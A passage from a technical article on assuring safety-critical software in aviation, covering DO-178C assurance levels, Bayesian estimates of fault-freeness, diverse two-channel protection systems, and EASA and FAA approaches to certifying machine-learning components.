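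The safety integrity levels (SILs) used in industry face the same criticism. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, found no technical basis for linking the techniques in IEC 61508 to the failure rates of its levels. The paper also describes a real system with 200,000 lines of new code, whose developers had followed a process for SIL 1. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained.

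Bishop then calculated the worst failure rate those faults could be expected to cause. A fault that causes frequent failures will probably show up in testing, and one that hardly ever causes a failure adds little to the rate. Faults between these extremes add the most, but after T hours of testing, each can be expected to add at most 1/(eT) failures per hour, where e is about 2.718. After 1,060 hours of final testing, one dangerous fault could cause a failure every 2,880 hours, and two could cause one every 1,440 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

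The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the bound was probably pessimistic. About 3% of the faults were dangerous. If 3% of failures were dangerous too, a dangerous failure would occur about every 14,000 hours. Bishop calls that assumption unjustified, and even with it the system would miss the SIL 1 target by a factor of seven. The system was acceptable in use because other safeguards limited the harm. Bishop expected that software developed by the same process, but with only 10,000 lines of code, would meet the target, because the number of faults grows with the size of the program. A list of techniques therefore can't guarantee a failure rate unless it also takes size into account.

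The National Research Council's committee similarly found that evidence for the effectiveness of certification in general "is hard to come by". It accepted that avionics software had fared well, at least compared with software in fields such as medical devices. But this did not show that any or all of the processes in DO-178B were necessary or cost-effective.

The committee also described a graded scheme that had not worked. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying software security, has seven assurance levels. Windows 2000 passed at level 4, the highest that commercial products usually seek, after an evaluation that cost many millions of dollars. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft added practical steps during development, such as running static analysis tools on the code. This version had about half the rate of critical security flaws in use that Windows 2000 had, even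 before anyone had evaluated it. The evaluations had concentrated on documents and security features, while attackers looked for mistakes anywhere in the code. The comparison with aircraft software is imperfect, because aircraft software rarely faces opponents who search for its faults. But the example shows that developers can meet the requirements of an assurance level without improving the product in the way its users care about.

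Daniels and Tudor reply that nearly thirty years of service experience show that satisfying the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C has been sufficient. Rushby also considers the approach effective, but thinks it "is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". Both views are compatible with the committee's, because the objectives as a whole, applied by the aviation industry, may be enough to keep aircraft safe even though nobody knows which of them contribute.

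It is hard to tell whether process-based assurance has kept software safe, because there is little to compare it with. DO-178B became the de facto standard worldwide, so no large group of airliners was developed without it. Avionics companies also don't publish their internal data, and outsiders learn about a fault mostly when it causes an incident. In a 2025 discussion on the system safety mailing list, *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, one contributor argued that the existence of companies with reliable software shows only that such software is possible. To provide evidence about methods, those companies would have to publish their processes together with the reliability they achieved.

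The committee wanted developers to state how dependable a system is and to argue for that claim with evidence, rather than rely on a standard. It expected the evidence to combine test results with analysis and to include the development process, but developers would have to explain why the process supported the claim.

### What else could explain the record

Aviation has other safeguards that could account for much of its success. Rushby points out that investigators examine every accident and incident, and that their findings shape later standards and designs. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar, and big changes come ten or twenty years apart, so a standard can stay current even if it is revised slowly. Relatively few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience. Aircraft makers work closely with these suppliers and test complete aircraft extensively, although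 developers don't count those tests toward compliance with DO-178B.

The committee thought the standard might work partly through its effect on people. Avionics developers know that lives depend on their code, and a demanding process may encourage them to be careful and to value criticism, even if some of its procedures find few mistakes. If so, the process is still useful, but another industry could copy all the objectives and not get the same result.

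Pilots, backup systems and repairs could also produce a good accident record from fairly ordinary software. Bishop's 2013 paper gives a simple model. Suppose a program contains N dangerous faults. Each time one of them causes a failure, engineers find and correct it with probability p_fix, so on average a fault causes 1/p_fix failures before it is gone. If each failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

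N × p_acc / p_fix

This assumes that airlines ground the fleet during each attempted repair. In Bishop's example, there is one dangerous fault, engineers have a one-in-ten chance of correcting it after each failure, and one failure in a thousand causes an accident. The fleet would then have ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying for the three months that each repair takes, the result depends on how often the software fails, but only weakly:

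| Dangerous failures of the software | Expected accidents over the life of the fleet |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | About 0.06 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | About 0.02 |
| Once in 100,000 hours | About 0.013 |

In Bishop's model, software that fails a hundred times as often causes less than five times as many accidents. A nearly accident-free record is therefore compatible with very different failure rates, so it can't show by itself that the assurance levels made the software reliable. Bishop's inputs are estimates, and in the model the first passengers, whose flights reveal the faults, face a higher risk.

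These safeguards don't always hold. In September 2004, a countdown timer in a control centre near Los Angeles reached zero and shut down the system that controllers used to talk to aircraft. The FAA knew about the fault and had ordered a restart every 30 days while it distributed a correction, but staff had not followed the order. The backup system failed within a minute. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and only their onboard collision-avoidance systems prevented a collision. This was ground software, which regulators certify under different criteria, but because no aircraft collided, the accident rate would not have included the failure.

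The first 737 MAX failure to draw wide attention was a crash, and a second crash followed before Boeing had corrected the fault. Learning from failures works well only when most of them are survivable and are fixed quickly.

Some of aviation's advantages may also be weakening. Writing around 2012, Rushby saw companies outsourcing much of their software work to firms without a tradition of safety culture, while aircraft makers supervised their suppliers less closely than before. The FAA delegates much of its checking to engineers it approves, who usually work for the manufacturers. At the new firms, these engineers were often outside consultants, who might know less about the system. If the good record depends more on experience and supervision than on the objectives, it could get worse even if every program still met all the objectives for its level.

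## Can an assurance level be turned back into a probability?

DO-178C's objectives concern correctness, while the limits on failure conditions are probabilities, and no rule converts one into the other. A group of researchers, most of them at City University London, has spent decades studying a possible way to connect them. They treat assurance work as evidence that a program contains no dangerous fault, and express the strength of that evidence as a probability. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) gave an early formal account of the idea.

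"Fault-free" here means that the program will never cause a dangerous failure, however long it runs. The program is judged against the requirements it should have had rather than the written ones. The 737 MAX's MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly but was not fault-free in this sense.

### The chance of a fault and the chance of a failure

A fault-free program cannot fail, so the whole risk comes from the possibility that the program is faulty:

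P(failure) = P(faulty) × P(failure if faulty)

If an assessor uses cautious estimates for both factors, the true probability is at most their product. Rushby observes that nuclear assessors and aviation authorities each rely on one factor and give no credit for the other. Nuclear assessors assume the software is faulty, which sets the first factor to one, and use tests to estimate the second. If they accepted that assurance work leaves at most a one-in-ten chance of a fault, tests would only have to show a probability of one in 100 to meet a target of one in 1,000. At 99% confidence, that takes about 460 demands instead of 4,600.

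Aviation authorities in effect assume that a faulty program will fail, and rely on assurance work to make faults unlikely. On that assumption, a failure rate below one in a billion would mean that no more than about one level A program in a billion was faulty. Rushby doubts this. He thinks tests of complete aircraft may already keep a faulty program's probability of failure below one in 1,000. Combined with his guess of one failure in ten million hours, that figure suggests that about one level A program in 10,000 is faulty. If the tests make a faulty program even less likely to fail, the share of faulty programs must be larger to produce the same failure rate.

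The possibility of having no faults matters most over long periods. If a program is fault-free with probability P, and otherwise fails on each demand with probability q, its chance of surviving n demands is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this to explain the assurance levels. According to the paper, the extra objectives at higher levels raise P by giving certifiers more confidence that the program is fault-free.

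Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that 90% confidence that a program is fault-free would by itself satisfy the FAA's limit as stated in words, that a catastrophic failure should never happen in the life of all aircraft of a type. It might not satisfy the numerical limit of one failure in a billion hours. If the other 10% is the chance of faults that cause a failure once in a million hours, the average rate is one failure in ten million hours, a hundred times the limit. Ninety per cent is also low for an aircraft with many critical programs. If there were a hundred, each with an independent 90% chance of being fault-free, the chance that all of them were fault-free would be about one in 38,000. At 99% each, it would be 37%.

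### Where to put the other 10%

Failure-free use adds to the confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a protection system is fault-free, and the system then handles n demands without failing. The chance that it handles n more depends on how often it would fail if it were faulty, which the assessor doesn't know. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst case puts the whole remaining 10% on a single failure probability q. This q is neither very large nor very small, because a system with a very large q would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very small q would probably survive the next n demands too.

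Let x be (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system gets through n demands. Before the test, the chance of getting through n demands is 0.9 + 0.1x, and the chance of getting through 2n is 0.9 + 0.1x². Once the first n have gone well, the chance of surviving the next n is therefore

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is smallest when x² + 18x − 9 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.487 and a survival chance of 97.4%. If n is 1,000, the worst q is about one failure in 1,400 demands. A system with that failure rate would have had an almost even chance of passing the test.

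Without the 90%, the chance was only 50% in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, which initially treated all failure rates as equally likely. If an assessor assumes nothing, the chance could be as low as zero, because the system might be one that fails almost every time and has been extraordinarily lucky so far.

The same calculation gives the worst case for other periods and other starting points:

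| Further demands, after n without failure | Starting from 90% confidence | Starting from 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| n | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| 10n | 92.7% | 59.6% |
| 100n | 90.5% | 51.6% |

Over long periods the result falls back towards the initial confidence. This is a problem for a new aircraft type, which might make 100 million to a billion flights in its life but only about a thousand before certification. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers initially need confidence only for about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then give confidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. At the outset, though, there may still be a 10% chance of a failure at some point.

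Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how quickly a fleet may grow on this basis. Starting from 90% confidence, a failure-free record supports about 94% confidence for five times as much further use. For a fleet of constant size, one failure-free year therefore supports the next five years of use. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet reaches the same limit on further use in 1.45 years.

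### Conservative Bayesian inference

The general method is called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test (the prior distribution) and updates these probabilities with the results. Few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution. In the conservative version, they state only the parts they can defend, such as a 90% chance that the software has no faults, and calculate the worst conclusion that any prior distribution with those parts could give.

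A distribution that looks pessimistic is no substitute for the worst case. Suppose an assessor spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all failure probabilities. A faulty system then fails half the time on average, which seems very cautious, but a few successes are enough to rule out most such systems. After 1,000 successes, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is one in 18,000, compared with one in 38 in the worst case.

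Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for any number of ranges of failure probability, including tests in which some demands fail. In the worst case, all the probability in each range again sits on a single point, usually at one end of the range. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the next 46 demands succeed. If all failure probabilities are equally likely before testing, 4,602 successes are enough. If the assessor instead keeps only three figures from that distribution, the number rises to 46,861. Those figures are the chances that the failure probability is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. The assessor needs more than 42,000 extra successes because they no longer assume the other details of the distribution, which they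 might not have been able to justify.

If the assessor has stated only a probability that the program is free of faults, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future operation without failure to zero, however long the program ran without failing before. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, because users normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product that fails until someone has found the cause. Salako and Muhammad show that confidence can recover if the assessor also has strong evidence that the program is very reliable even if it is faulty.

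These calculations treat the demands as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method to tests whose outcomes may be related, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

### A complex channel and a simple one

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two programs. Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) identifies a case in which a similar multiplication is valid. A plant has two channels, either of which can make it safe by itself. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may be fault-free. Littlewood had helped assess Sizewell B's two protection systems, which fit this pattern, and the primary one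 had about 100,000 lines of code.

The channels can fail together only if A fails and B is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which a faulty B fails whenever A does. The chance of a joint failure is then at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that B is faulty. A hard demand may cause two ordinary programs to fail at once, but it can't make B faulty, because any fault in B was there before the demand arrived.

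The two numbers are still estimates, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If channel A fails in a test because someone misunderstood the requirements, the assessor may also lose confidence in B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for mistakes common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing both p_A and p_B by ten would lower the result only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because C would then account for almost all of it. The value of C is a cautious convention borrowed from British nuclear practice, and nobody has measured it.

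The Airbus A340 fuel incident was essentially a common-cause failure. A separate unit could warn of low fuel, but the computer that displayed warnings ignored that unit unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them still counted as working, so the unit's warnings were not displayed.

Littlewood and Povyakalo showed how to avoid assuming that the assessor's doubts are independent. They summarise their method as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p_B is, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability may be tiny instead of zero.

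A second channel can also act when it shouldn't. In the invented spoiler design, the valve controller might hold the panels down after a normal landing. Littlewood and Rushby include the risk from such needless actions in the system's total risk.

### Where the 90% could come from

All these results start from a number that somebody has to supply, and Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for it. A company may have used the same process for a series of similar products that all proved fault-free, or it may know roughly how many faults there were to begin with and what share its checks usually find.

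The first source requires many products. By the zero-failure rule, applied to programs instead of hours, 29 comparable fault-free programs would support a 90% probability of being fault-free at 95% confidence, and 99% would take 299 programs. The company also can't be certain that any of its old programs is fault-free. It knows only that nobody has found a dangerous fault in years of use, so Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating the programs as having a very low failure probability. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues show how to draw cautious conclusions from such experience.

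Expert judgment is the usual alternative, but there is little reason to trust it here. People tend to estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software assessors see few products, and may never learn whether one that works well has a hidden fault. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, listed the ways a formal proof of correctness can mislead and proposed weights for them. Littlewood and Rushby think the probability that a formally verified channel has a fault could credibly be between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but concede that nobody has experience assessing such figures.

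Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 programs would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements if all 100 had met all seven objectives in one part of DO-178C. They also proposed counting the systems in service that had never had such a failure. The certifiers' answers would show what they believe, but checking their calibration would require the kind of data that avionics companies don't publish.

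A high figure is much more plausible for a small program than for a large one. The average rate for Ada code in the C-130J study amounts to about one safety-relevant anomaly in every 4,000 lines. If such faults occurred at random at that rate, a program of 200 lines would have a 95% chance of containing none, while one of 10,000 lines would have only an 8% chance. (Code that had finished verification should do better.)

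A narrow claim also helps. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood consider only whether a program always finishes its work on time. Their simple channel contains only the critical tasks and starts them at fixed times, so engineers can calculate an upper limit on how long each one takes.

### Self-driving cars and image classifiers

An image classifier would be fault-free only if it never made a dangerous mistake on any image it could receive in use. Its developers normally see mistakes during testing and set a target above zero for them, as Pai did for missed No Entry signs. If any of those mistakes would be dangerous, P is zero, and long-term survival no longer has a lower limit. Bishop and colleagues accept that a very simple system may have a zero failure probability, but they don't generally accept this for the control functions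 of self-driving cars.

They propose instead using confidence that the failure probability is below some very small bound. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a car will cause less than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accidents during road tests. Each car-month of driving without an accident then supports about three more. The developer could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, then keep the nine running for another 4.3 months. At 10,000 kilometres per car each month, the three-to-one approximation holds for about the first 100 car-months.

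After that, the bound becomes the limit. If the assessor starts with a bound of one failure in 1,000 demands, the method will never support a better figure, even after a billion safe demands. Developers would need other evidence, such as simulated driving, to improve the bound as the fleet grew. Because they update the software often, they would also have to show that no update had made it less safe before counting kilometres driven on earlier versions.

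Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied conservative Bayesian inference to road tests of self-driving cars, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended the work. Bishop and colleagues summarise one result: developers would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a type of car causes no more deaths per mile than the average US driver, but an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than that target would need only 69 million. That prior confidence would have to be based on evidence about the car, and the 2020 paper notes that most established assurance methods can't handle such cars.

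Bishop and colleagues see more promise in simple safety monitors, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle ahead. In a mine or factory, such a monitor might be simple enough to have a high chance of being fault-free. On public roads, dangerous situations are harder to recognise, and a car that braked at every possible danger would be of little use.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues estimate a classifier's failure probability, defined as the probability that it misclassifies a random input from real use, without assuming that it might be fault-free. In the image collections they cite, pictures of different things differ enough that all slight variations of one picture should have the same label. An assessor can therefore estimate the share of each picture's variations that the classifier gets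 wrong, then average these shares, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. If 10% of the images in use are foggy, its overall error rate is about 0.6%, and if 20% are foggy, it is about 1.1%. The estimate therefore depends on the operational profile as well as on the classifier. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. They found it hard to obtain the prior knowledge that Bayesian methods need, and even a large test set covers only a tiny part of all possible images.

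*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a range of prior distributions and calculates ranges for a language model's failure probability and its chance of completing a number of future tasks without failure. A model that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tasks in a row.

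## What do aviation authorities require of learned components?

Most methods for estimating a learned component's reliability start from some confidence in how its developers built it. For conventional airborne software, that confidence comes from meeting the objectives of DO-178C. If the software is a neural network, developers cannot meet some of those objectives, and can meet others without learning anything about the network.

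### What a neural network does to DO-178C

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output by repeating a simple calculation. The network multiplies numbers by stored weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The code for this can be a few short loops. Whether a network detects No Entry signs or birds depends mostly on its weights. A training procedure sets all of these weights, and there can be millions of them.

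Under DO-178C, developers trace each piece of code to a requirement. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider this practically impossible for a neural network's weights, because people can't read a network the way they read a program. As a result, several objectives that apply above level D can't be met. Reviewers can't link the detailed design to the requirements or judge whether it is accurate and consistent, and testers can't show that their tests cover everything the weights specify.

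Structural coverage, by contrast, becomes too easy to achieve with a neural network. A single image passes through every loop in the code. If the code's only decision is whether a sum is negative, that image produces thousands of sums, some negative and some positive, so the decision comes out both ways. Even level A requires no more than that for a decision with one condition. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input ran 100% of the code. A network with random weights, which recognises nothing, would also reach full coverage. Full coverage of a network is therefore no evidence that the tests or requirements are complete.

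The rest of DO-178C is less affected. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance apply to a network at any level, much as they do to other software.

### Level D without new rules

The objectives that do not work for neural networks do not apply at level D, so Dmitriev and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers could already certify a level D network under the existing standards.

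They treat training as part of designing the system, before software development begins. The software team receives a trained network with fixed weights and writes code that carries out its arithmetic. In DO-178C's terms, the network takes the place of the low-level requirements, as existing guidance already allows for executable models. Level D does not require developers to trace or review low-level requirements or to measure structural coverage. The high-level requirements are still ordinary sentences, for example about the distance at which the detector must report a sign, and developers can test the finished program against them.

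Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler option of treating the weights as a configuration file. DO-178C has rules for such files, but the developers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which for a large network is all of its behaviour.

The argument is convincing as a reading of the rules, but it mainly shows how little level D requires. A tester of conventional software can often assume that inputs handled by the same branch of the code will give similar results, so a few tests can represent many. A network has no such branches, so recognising twenty signs correctly is weak evidence that it will recognise the twenty-first, especially in fog. Developers could meet the same objectives for both kinds of program and still have much less reason to trust the network.

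Aviation authorities have not treated the existing design assurance objectives as enough for learned components. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assuring the safety of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA asks for learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its performance requirements and copes with new inputs and disturbances. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the steps and compare the European and American approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as applicants rather than regulators.

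Pai's detector of No Entry signs is an example (the details here are invented). The developers begin with the airports, weather and taxiing speeds in which crews will use the whole system. From these they derive the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component, which is more detailed and describes what the camera receives. Distance from the sign becomes the sign's width in pixels, and weather becomes a range of brightness and contrast. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the ODD has to include how often different values occur as well as their limits. Carmakers use the same term for the operating conditions of the whole vehicle.

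The ODD determines what data the developers need. If they divide six conditions into five ranges each, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A set of 100,000 images, spread evenly, would have about six per combination. Real collections are uneven and may have no images of a wet sign at dusk through a dirty lens. EASA wants developers to set requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and to check the data against them.

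Next, the developers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to tune the model (which is different from validating requirements), and the test set to evaluate the result. If they kept changing the network in response to test results and retesting it on the same images, they would gradually fit it to the test set. The images in each set also have to differ enough from those in the others. Successive frames from one taxi run are nearly identical, so dividing them at random between training and testing would make the network look better than it is.

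A test set drawn at random from the collected images also lacks any conditions missing from the collection. If the collection has no night images, the network can pass without ever having processed one. Hayhurst and colleagues' warning about tests written from the code applies here too, so developers should choose test data based on the ODD rather than on the images they collected.

Then the developers train the network on the ground, before it enters service. They record the data, settings and tools so that engineers can later trace each version to what produced it. They don't have to show that the training procedure always produces a safe network, but if they want to claim that it does, they must qualify the training tools. EASA prefers them to rely as little as possible on those tools and concentrate on the finished network, whose weights no longer change.

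The finished network must generalise, meaning it must work on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA asks for a numerical bound on how far its performance could fall on such inputs. Establishing that bound usually takes both extensive tests and theoretical analysis. The network must also be robust against small disturbances and abnormal conditions. To test this for the detector, developers might add noise, glare or raindrops to images it recognises and count how many it then misses.

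Developers should also be able to explain the network's results to an appropriate extent. A heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the result, might show that the detector relies on red markings painted on the taxiway instead of the sign. The detector would then fail wherever the paint had worn off. If the developers can't get enough insight into the network, EASA expects other safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

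Finally, the developers transfer the network to the aircraft. They may have trained it on powerful computers with software unsuited to safety-critical use. The aircraft's computers have less memory and processing power, so the developers might, for example, store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which slightly changes the network's calculations. EASA requires them to document each conversion and show that it has not made the network worse. If they later change the onboard computer, they must determine which earlier evidence still applies.

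From here the ordinary standards apply, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. Engineers can use them to show that the code follows its design. Whether the network on the aircraft still behaves like the trained one depends on several items working together, so the standards are not enough to fully show this and engineers have to check it after integration.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. Learning assurance adds another V, which makes a W. In the version used for the draft industry standard, the added V comes first, running from the component's requirements down through data and training and back up through verification of the trained network. The conventional V then runs down to code and hardware and back up to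 tests of the whole system.

The scheme still leaves much to the developers. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA states objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, gives a long list of relevant evidence but leaves open how much would be sufficient for a component of a given criticality. Years of practice could inform the choice of which checks DO-178C adds at each level, but there is little experience to show which checks find the dangerous mistakes in learned components.

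### Process or finished product

Learning assurance extends process-based assurance to learned components. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, is drafting an industry standard based on the same idea, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. FAA staff take part in the discussions, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes development processes rather than evaluation of the component that will fly. McDermid raised a similar objection to the standards for conventional software.

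In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to set requirements for each and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD, which is intended, and outside it, which is not |
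| Expected error | The statistical error of its predictions in use |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

The FAA has a good reason to want such measurements. Reviewers of a conventional program read the code that the aircraft will run, but records of how carefully someone collected images don't show what a network learned from them. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can make mistakes on different images, even though their developers followed the same process.

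However, measurements also depend on process. An expected error applies only to conditions like those in the test data, and the main evidence that the test data represent real use is the record of how the developers chose them. If the test set contains near-copies of the training images, the measured error will be very low but won't show how well the component handles new images.

The two authorities are closer than their general statements suggest. EASA's requirements for performance, generalisation and robustness also concern the finished network, and the FAA's sixth characteristic concerns the data. The draft standard is similarly mixed. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for an FAA meeting, the committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. It also treats a deployed model as software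 that is either correct or incorrect. These positions are consistent only if a "correct" model can make an accepted number of errors. For example, a detector that misses one sign in a hundred would be correct if its requirements allowed that many misses.

A larger difference is the order in which the agencies work. EASA began with a general framework, outlined in its first AI roadmap in 2020, and wants usable guidance in place before it approves applications. The FAA started with real projects. The principles in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* include using existing processes wherever they are adequate and starting with low-criticality functions. Where existing processes fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method for that project and record it in an issue paper.

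### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace used this procedure for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate the best altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The function was put at level D because it only gives advice and the pilot always decides. Collins and the FAA chose this function as a low-risk trial.

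Collins described the network's structure and operational design domain, how its engineers collected the training data and trained the network, and the test results. The FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy its regulations and approved an issue paper for the function. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that developers can certify new machine learning methods under existing processes if they supply enough data and analysis.

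The case only partly supports the 2022 argument. The existing regulations were flexible enough for a level D network, but the FAA looked at training data and an ODD, neither of which is mentioned in DO-178C's level D objectives. The issue paper also settles only a method of showing compliance, which is weaker evidence than a record of safe use.

The function was easier to check than most. If the original algorithm gives the right altitude for any set of inputs, engineers can compare the network with it as often as they like, without people labeling the data. No such algorithm exists for photographs of taxiways. The trial was also at level D, so it isn't evidence about level C, where DO-178C begins to require the detailed traces and reviews that can't be done for networks.

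### How critical a learned component may be

EASA set its current limit in the second issue of its Concept Paper, its March 2024 guidance for early applicants. The agency will initially accept only learned components that contain no items at level A or B. Developers must also train the network on examples with known answers (supervised learning), and the network must not keep learning in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the exclusion of levels A and B to scarce operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

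The draft of ED-324/ARP6983 has the same limit. Engineers still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if it gives a level above C. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

For now, learned components are therefore limited to functions whose failure is classified as no worse than major, unless other parts of the system can meet the higher assurance level. EASA separately rates AI systems from 0 to 3 by how much authority they take over from people. An AI adviser might be at level 1 on this scale and level D for assurance.

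Most of the rules were still unfinished in late 2026:

| Document | Purpose | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for AI that assists people or works with them | Published March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | First proposed regulations, with general specifications for trustworthy AI | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed March 2026 |
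| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing learned components | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Principles for introducing AI | Published 2024; methods agreed project by project |

The industry standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In the autumn of 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's public page, still listed the standard as a draft, with supporting material, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027. EASA had worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support EASA's own rules, which the European Union's AI Act requires.

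EASA has not finished its rules either. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the agency still had to respond to the comments on its first proposal, which sets general standards. A second proposal will apply those standards to particular fields of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, but had not done so by the time of Ryan's report.

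EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its Concept Paper that extends the guidance to systems whose human user may be remote or absent. This is a step towards giving AI more authority, but not in itself a step towards levels A and B.

The FAA's roadmap contains no detailed certification rules. The agency did not appear close to issuing any on 28 September 2026, when its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject.

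### A conventional monitor around a learned part

Engineers could try to get around the ceiling by adding a simpler safeguard. Suppose a neural network finds the runway in camera images and steers the aircraft during an approach. A large steering error near the ground could be catastrophic, so a network working alone would need level A. The engineers add a conventional program that calculates a safe corridor from satellite positions and the runway's surveyed coordinates. If the aircraft leaves the corridor, this monitor disconnects the network and starts a climb.

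The monitor compares a few numbers with limits, and doesn't need the network's estimate of the runway's position or the reasons for it. Its developers can therefore trace each line of code to a requirement and achieve full MC/DC. If the monitor and the network are independent, a catastrophe requires the network to steer wrongly and the monitor to miss it. The two then form a functional failure set, and ARP4754A's ordinary rules would allow the monitor to be at level A and the network at level C, the highest level now open to learned components.

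Littlewood and Rushby's calculation for a complex channel and a simple one suits this design, but the engineers would have to look for hidden links between the two parts. If they labelled the training images with the same runway coordinates that the monitor uses, one wrong survey entry could cause errors in both. They would also have to choose the corridor's width carefully. If it is too wide, the aircraft may be too low to climb away by the time it leaves the corridor. A corridor that is too narrow will make the monitor abandon so many safe approaches that crews stop using the system.

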